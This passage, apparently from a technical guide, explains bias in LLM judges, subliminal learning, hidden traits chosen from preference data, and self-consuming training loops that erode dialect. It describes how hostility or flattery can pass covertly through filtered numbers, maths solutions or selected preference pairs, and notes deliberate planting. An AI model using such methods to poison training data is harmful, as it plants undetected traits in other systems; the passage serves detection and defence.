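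| Judge's fine-tuning data | Self-preference, 8B | Self-preference, 70B | Human summary chosen, 8B | Human summary chosen, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.24 | 5% | under 1% |
| Written by one model | 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.18 | 21% | 1% to 2% |
| Written by several models | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 25% | 1% to 11% |
| Written by people | −0.01 | 0.06 | 51% | 10% |

Human-written data removed the small judge's preference for machine text, but the large judge still chose the machine summary about 90% of the time. Synthetic data also reduced the preference, especially when it came from several models. For the large judge, data from several small models worked as well as human data.

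These figures don't show how much of the preference was bias. The machine summaries may have been better, and the scores include no independent human ratings. Schaffelder and Gatt also report that, after training on human data, the small judge chose every source's summaries almost exactly half the time. Its 51% could therefore mean that it had become fair or that it could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones. A developer who tries this remedy should check that the judge still rejects summaries with obvious mistakes.

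Familiarity may be part of the cause, since earlier research linked self-preference to how easily a model can predict a text. Schaffelder and Gatt measured this with perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. The small Llama model's median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on other models' answers and 7.0 on human ones. In Elle's experiments, African American Language was also harder for base models to predict than mainstream English, with a difference equivalent to about 1.75 times the perplexity. A judge that rewards familiar text could therefore disadvantage both human writing and dialect, though neither study tested that link.

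Preference leakage, covered in the previous section, is a related problem in which a judge favours students trained on its own family's text.

### Traits that no reader would notice

In the examples so far, a careful reader could see what the judge had rewarded. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that a trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it. They call this subliminal learning. In the best-known experiment, they told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a second copy of the model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

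Models also passed on more worrying traits. Cloud and colleagues took a model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code and had it solve school mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions with no sign of hostility. A student model trained on these solutions gave harmful or hostile replies to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

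The effect appeared only when both models started from the same parameters or closely matched ones. A short calculation shows why. Suppose training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\delta$ from the shared starting point, and let $J$ describe how the model's output on some text changes with its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. A student that learns to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction $J^\top J\delta$, and

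$$\delta \cdot (J^\top J\,\delta) = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different parameters, they don't share $J$ and the argument fails.

A judge can reject only what is visible in an output, so if biased feedback has already shaped a generator, choosing its best-looking outputs may not stop the bias from passing to a student with the same base model. Developers often use a generator and student that share a base model, for example when they train a generator's successor on its outputs.

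How often this happens in practice is disputed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a common training shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments with Qwen and Gemma models, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves up to 50% of the time with its usual system prompt and about 13% without one, compared with 9% before training.

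But data can carry a trait even when a model trained on it doesn't pick the trait up. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found Llama models that hardly picked up an animal preference under the usual training. The preference appeared when they added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. Later tests produced the effect at every rank, and with all weights trained, by adjusting the learning rate and using more data. Because subliminal learning depends on training settings, a developer can't assume that theirs will prevent it.

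### Hidden traits in ordinary preference data

Using a student from a different family blocked most transmission in the number experiments. It offers less protection when the trait lies in the choice of examples. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected subsets of pairs from existing preference datasets. Training on these subsets gave models new preferences or a different persona, or made them reply in a language that appeared nowhere in the data. The same subset worked on models with different architectures.

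Their explanation is that almost any example leans slightly towards or against a given trait, and many slight leanings add up. Suppose the leanings of individual pairs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The leanings of 25,000 random pairs would typically add up to about 158 in one direction or the other. In a subset of the same size with an average leaning of 0.05, they would add up to about 1,250, though no single pair would look unusual. Lecture notes from MIT describe such effects as amplifying tendencies a model already has, not as teaching it something new.

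Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25,000 pairs from a public collection of 740,000. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to select one subset for flattery and another for hostility to people. Compared with DPO on random pairs, DPO on these subsets strengthened the intended trait in that model and in four unrelated models.

In both studies, the researchers chose the subsets to produce a trait. An ordinary judge also chooses a subset, and if it has a faint but consistent bias, it might produce a similar effect by accident. Neither team tested this, although Hu and colleagues say other researchers have begun to find evidence of similar effects outside such constructed datasets. Cloud and colleagues warn that someone could also plant a trait deliberately.

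### Screening the data

The simplest way to find visible losses is to count what the judge keeps. If a developer keeps one candidate in eight, that should include about 12.5% of the candidates written in dialect. If it includes only 7% of them, either the judge is marking them down for the dialect or they really are worse. Speakers of the dialect can review a sample of the rejected candidates to find out which.

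Hidden traits need a different approach. Cloud and colleagues gave a model the owl teacher's numbers to read in its prompt, and its preferences didn't change, so an AI judge may see nothing wrong with such data. Hu and colleagues instead developed a tool called SALVE, which looks for an instruction that would explain the dataset:

1. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns a string of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt and makes the data as predictable as possible.
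2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. It builds up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

When the number sequences came from a teacher that loved a certain animal, the recovered instruction named that animal in 18 of 20 runs. One began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". For the preference data, the researchers had a language model read each recovered instruction and guess how training would change a student. For almost every student, the instruction from at least one of three runs led to frequent correct guesses, while instructions recovered from random pairs almost never did. The tool also adds made-up details, such as a remark about being judgemental about carbs in an instruction about flattery.

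A developer could run SALVE on the examples a judge kept and on a random sample of the same candidates, then compare the two resulting instructions. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain a hidden effect, and they caution that one instruction may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. SALVE could easily miss a judge's slight bias against one dialect, which a paired audit of the judge measures directly.

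## What happens when preferred outputs train the next generator?

A judge with a slight bias against a dialect may exclude only a few examples from one dataset. The loss can grow if the next generator trains on that dataset and the same judge then selects from the new generator's outputs. This loop can form without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers users four pictures per request, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones they chose to enlarge. A generator trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from those users' preferences.

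Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. In their model, each round has three steps:

1. The generator produces $K$ candidates.
2. A judge picks one of them. The chance of picking candidate $x_k$ is $e^{r(x_k)} / \sum_j e^{r(x_j)}$, where $r$ is the score. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model.
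3. The next generator trains only on the picks.

They proved that the average of $e^r$ rises until it reaches its maximum. If $r_*$ is the highest score the first generator can reach, the average grows in round $t$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The more the outputs' scores vary, the faster the average score rises. Since the average can't rise forever, the variance must eventually fall to zero, leaving only outputs with the top score, though these can still differ in other ways. If two styles tie for the top score, both survive in their original ratio, but a style that scores even slightly lower disappears.

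The proof assumes that the scores never change and that each new generator reproduces the chosen data exactly. The developer doesn't need to know the scores, as long as people choose according to them.

### Why small differences grow

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the generator in round $t$ produces output $x$. After one round of selection and retraining, it becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + S}\right],$$

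where $S$ adds up $e^r$ for the other $K-1$ candidates, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what those candidates might be. Now divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $K$. With many candidates, $e^{r(x)}/K$ shrinks to nothing, and $S/K$ approaches the average of $e^r$ over everything the generator produces. This leaves

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its score, $r(x)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After $t$ rounds, the total multiplier before rescaling is $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution is the optimal solution to ordinary preference training with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten gentle rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one run of preference training with $\beta = 0.1$.

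### A minority style over ten rounds

As an illustration, suppose a minority style makes up 10% of a generator's outputs and scores 0.2 lower than the majority style. This is a weak preference, since a judge comparing one output of each style would pick the majority style only 55% of the time.

With many candidates per request, each round multiplies the minority's odds by $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82. The odds start at 1 to 9, or 0.111. After ten rounds they are $0.111 \times e^{-2} = 0.015$, a share of about 1.5%. After twenty rounds the share is 0.2%. With only two candidates, the decline is slower, and the minority's share is still 3.8% after ten rounds.

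A stricter judge would remove the minority faster. This judge sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate, no matter how many candidates there are, whereas best-of-$k$ selection always keeps the highest-scoring one.

Ferbach and colleagues saw the same kind of narrowing in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and the researchers used simulated choices to select 2,500 for retraining. When the score behind those choices was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the other nine classes almost disappeared within ten rounds.

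A second test is more relevant to accidental bias. The score was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, so the rule was not designed to favour any class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some than for others. A program supplied all the scores, so these experiments test the mathematics of the loop with a real generator but not how people choose.

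### When people disagree

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the proof to judges who are inconsistent or who differ from one another. Its model adds a random amount to each candidate's score. Without reference data, only the outputs with the highest average of $e^{\text{score}}$ remain.

But the random amounts are independent for each candidate, so the model includes nobody who consistently prefers a dialect. A simple calculation suggests that such people could change the outcome. Suppose one person in ten always picks a dialect output if there is one, and the other nine always pick a standard output. With many candidates per request, a tenth of the picks are in dialect in every round, and the dialect survives. With few candidates, many requests produce no dialect output, so the dialect's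 share shrinks. The dialect survives only if the number of candidates times the share of people who prefer it exceeds one, which here means more than ten candidates per request.

A reward model trained on the same people's pooled choices would remove this protection. The dialect would lose nine out of ten comparisons in the training data, so the model would score it 2.2 lower. If that model then picked from many candidates, the dialect's share would fall from 10% to 1.2% in one round.

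Outputs may also be selected twice before they train the next generator, by the developer and by users who share what they like. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) found in *The Alignment Game* that variety disappears faster when the developer and users agree completely. If their favourites only partly overlap, the training loop keeps only outputs that both favour. The researchers also prove that when the two sides have different favourites, such a loop can't simultaneously keep what only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point.

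They also conclude that if the two sides share no favourites, the developer largely decides the outcome by choosing first. This conclusion seems to depend on the details of their model. In the many-candidates formula, two selections multiply an output's probability by $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$, so the order of the selections doesn't matter and the outputs with the highest combined score survive.

### How reference data stabilizes the loop

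Developers can stop the decline by adding reference data to every round. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data is reference data, the new generator is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Selection still shrinks the minority, but the reference data puts some of it back each round. Selection removes less as the minority gets smaller, until the two effects balance. In the illustration, if a fifth of each round's data is reference data with the original 10% minority share, the minority's share settles near 5.9%.

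The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of reference data. The last column compares the long-run rise in the average score with the rise if the minority disappeared completely, to show how much of the gain is lost by keeping the process stable.

| Reference data in each round | Minority after ten rounds | Minority in the long run | Share of possible rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0% | 100% |
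| 5% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 77% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 41% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 14% |

This drop in score matters if the minority scores lower because its outputs contain more errors, since reference data that includes those errors will preserve them. If the minority scores lower only because the judge is biased against a dialect, the drop doesn't matter.

The formula also implies that the minority's share can't fall below $\alpha$ times its share of the reference data, even if the selected data contains none of it. If a fifth of the training data is reference data, and 10% of that is dialect, dialect makes up at least 2% of the training data, however biased the judge is. If the reference data contains no dialect, the minimum is zero.

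Zhao and colleagues studied when the mixed loop settles on one result. With unlimited candidates, any amount of reference data is enough, provided the top-scoring outputs already have some share, as they do in the illustration. With $K$ candidates, their proof requires the reference share $\alpha$ to be above $(K-1)/K$, or 75% for Midjourney's four pictures. Selection can magnify the difference between two starting points by up to $K$ times, and mixing in the same reference data multiplies it by $1-\alpha$, so the difference is certain to disappear only if $(1-\alpha)K$ is below one. Whether the loop also settles with less reference data is an open question.

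Reference data also limits the effect of small scoring errors. Without it, if two styles score almost the same, a tiny error can decide which one takes over completely. The takeover would be slow, since a score difference of 0.01 takes 69 rounds to halve a style's odds. With two candidates and 60% reference data, Zhao and colleagues' bound implies that score errors of up to 0.1 can never shift any style's share by more than ten percentage points.

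In the experiment with classifier confidence, Ferbach and colleagues used a mix of data that was two-thirds real. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average score rose at first and then levelled off.

### When several models train on one another's outputs

Web data contains the outputs of many models, so one developer's selection of outputs can affect another's generator. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that retrain on real data, their own outputs and each other's. They define a model's alignment as the average score its outputs get under its own users' preferences. When one model retrains without the other, more curated data improves its alignment, but when the two interact, more curation for one model can lower its own alignment or the other's.

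Let $g$ be the direction in which curated data pushes the first model's parameters, and $v$ the direction that would most improve its alignment. Once the loop has settled, the effect of slightly more curation is proportional to

$$v \cdot S g,$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how a push changes as it passes back and forth between the models. The effect can be negative if the curated data includes outputs from the other model that push the first one the wrong way. It can also be negative when $g$ is helpful by itself but the interaction turns it around. More curation is sure to help only if $g$ is close enough to $v$ and the interaction doesn't distort it too much. A similar formula gives the effect on the second model, with another matrix that translates the push into that model's parameters.

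An invented example shows the reversal. Suppose curation steadily pushes a model's dialect quality up by 1 and its formality down by 1. A second model learns from the first, and its outputs pass back half of the change in formality and also shift the first model's dialect quality by 0.8 times that change. Formality settles at −2, because $-1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -2$. Dialect quality settles at $1 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -0.6$, which is worse than with no curation. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, but their loop would never settle, because one component grows about 1.6-fold on each pass.

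Their experiments are better evidence. In a simulation with 24 parameters per model, more curation of the first model improved both models when the connection between them was weak. When the connection was strong, more curation still improved the first model but made the second worse.

They also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for users who prefer warm colours and one for users who prefer cool ones. Each trained on 8,000 pictures per round, half real and half curated. The researchers then gave the warm-colour model 2,000 more curated pictures per round and varied how much of each model's synthetic data came from the other.

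Extra curation improved the warm-colour model's alignment when the model took at most 30% of its synthetic data from its rival, but worsened it in a setting where the model took more. The cool-colour model tended to get worse when all its synthetic data came from the warm-colour model. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither produced what its users wanted, and extra curation had little effect. The additional pictures lowered the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of curation.

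The theory requires enough real data for the loop to settle, and strongly convex losses, which means the training error is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Large neural networks don't have strongly convex losses. The image generators didn't either, but their parameters had almost stopped changing by round 54. The researchers chose opposing colour preferences to provoke a conflict, so the experiment shows that curation can backfire but doesn't establish that it often does.

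A test with two small language models shows how such effects could go unnoticed. One model summarized long articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's scores improved on the other task's texts but hardly changed on its own task.

### When tastes follow what people see

The discussion so far has assumed that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models preferences that drift towards whatever the generator produces most, in which case an early advantage can decide the outcome.

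In a hypothetical example, a generator produces two styles that people would like equally if they saw them equally often. The first happens to make up 55% of outputs and the second 45%, and people's preference for the first equals the difference in shares, 0.10. Selection from many candidates raises the first style's share to 57.5%. People now see it more often and like it more, so the next round raises its share to 61%. After nine rounds, its share is 99%. If the first style had started at 45%, the second would have reached 99% instead.

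If reference data containing equal amounts of both makes up a fifth of each round, the early leader still ends with 81%. If it makes up more than a third, both starting points lead to an even split. These figures come from applying the researchers' equations to an invented case, but they show the general result that enough reference data replaces several possible outcomes with a single stable one.

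The proofs cover a narrower range of cases than this example suggests. For clearly different kinds of output, the proof that the leading kind takes over applies only if that kind already makes up more than seven-eighths of the outputs and people's preferences already strongly favor it. The proof that there is a single outcome requires far more reference data than the example does. With the settings in the researchers' experiments, synthetic data would have to make up less than one part in ten billion.

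Those experiments again used CIFAR-10, with simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% over 20 rounds of purely synthetic training. Cats came to dominate in the same way when users initially preferred them. With 90% real data, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever class the users preferred at first.

This is weak evidence about changing tastes. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's outputs each round, so the original preference still had 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. Fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result, though the researchers report that faster drift didn't change the overall pattern. The experiments do relax the assumption of full retraining, since each round only fine-tuned the existing generator for 1,000 steps.

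### Choosing reference data to protect rare cases

Reference data doesn't have to match the real world's proportions. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the generator's output. They assumed that real pictures of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as pictures of airplanes. Their method searches for the cheapest mixture of reference data that meets the 8% minimum for all four classes. The table compares this mixture with one that contains all ten classes equally.

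| Reference data | Share of each round's data | Cost per round | Smallest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The chosen mixture and an equal mixture both met the target, but the chosen one cost about two-thirds as much. The method still relies on a minimum share of 8% of the total data for each protected class. If reference data is 33% of the total, each class needs about 24% of the reference data to guarantee that minimum, so the four protected classes take up nearly all of it.

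In the earlier illustration, a developer who wants to keep the minority style at 10% could raise its share of the reference data from 10% to about 17%, provided the judge's bias is 0.2. To guarantee 10% whatever the bias, half of the reference data would have to be in the minority style.

Real examples of a rare dialect may be too scarce to serve as reference data. Ferbach and colleagues' results also hold when the reference data comes from the first generator, so a developer could save a large sample of that generator's outputs before any selection and mix it into every later round. This would preserve the dialect only at the frequency and quality with which the first generator produced it.
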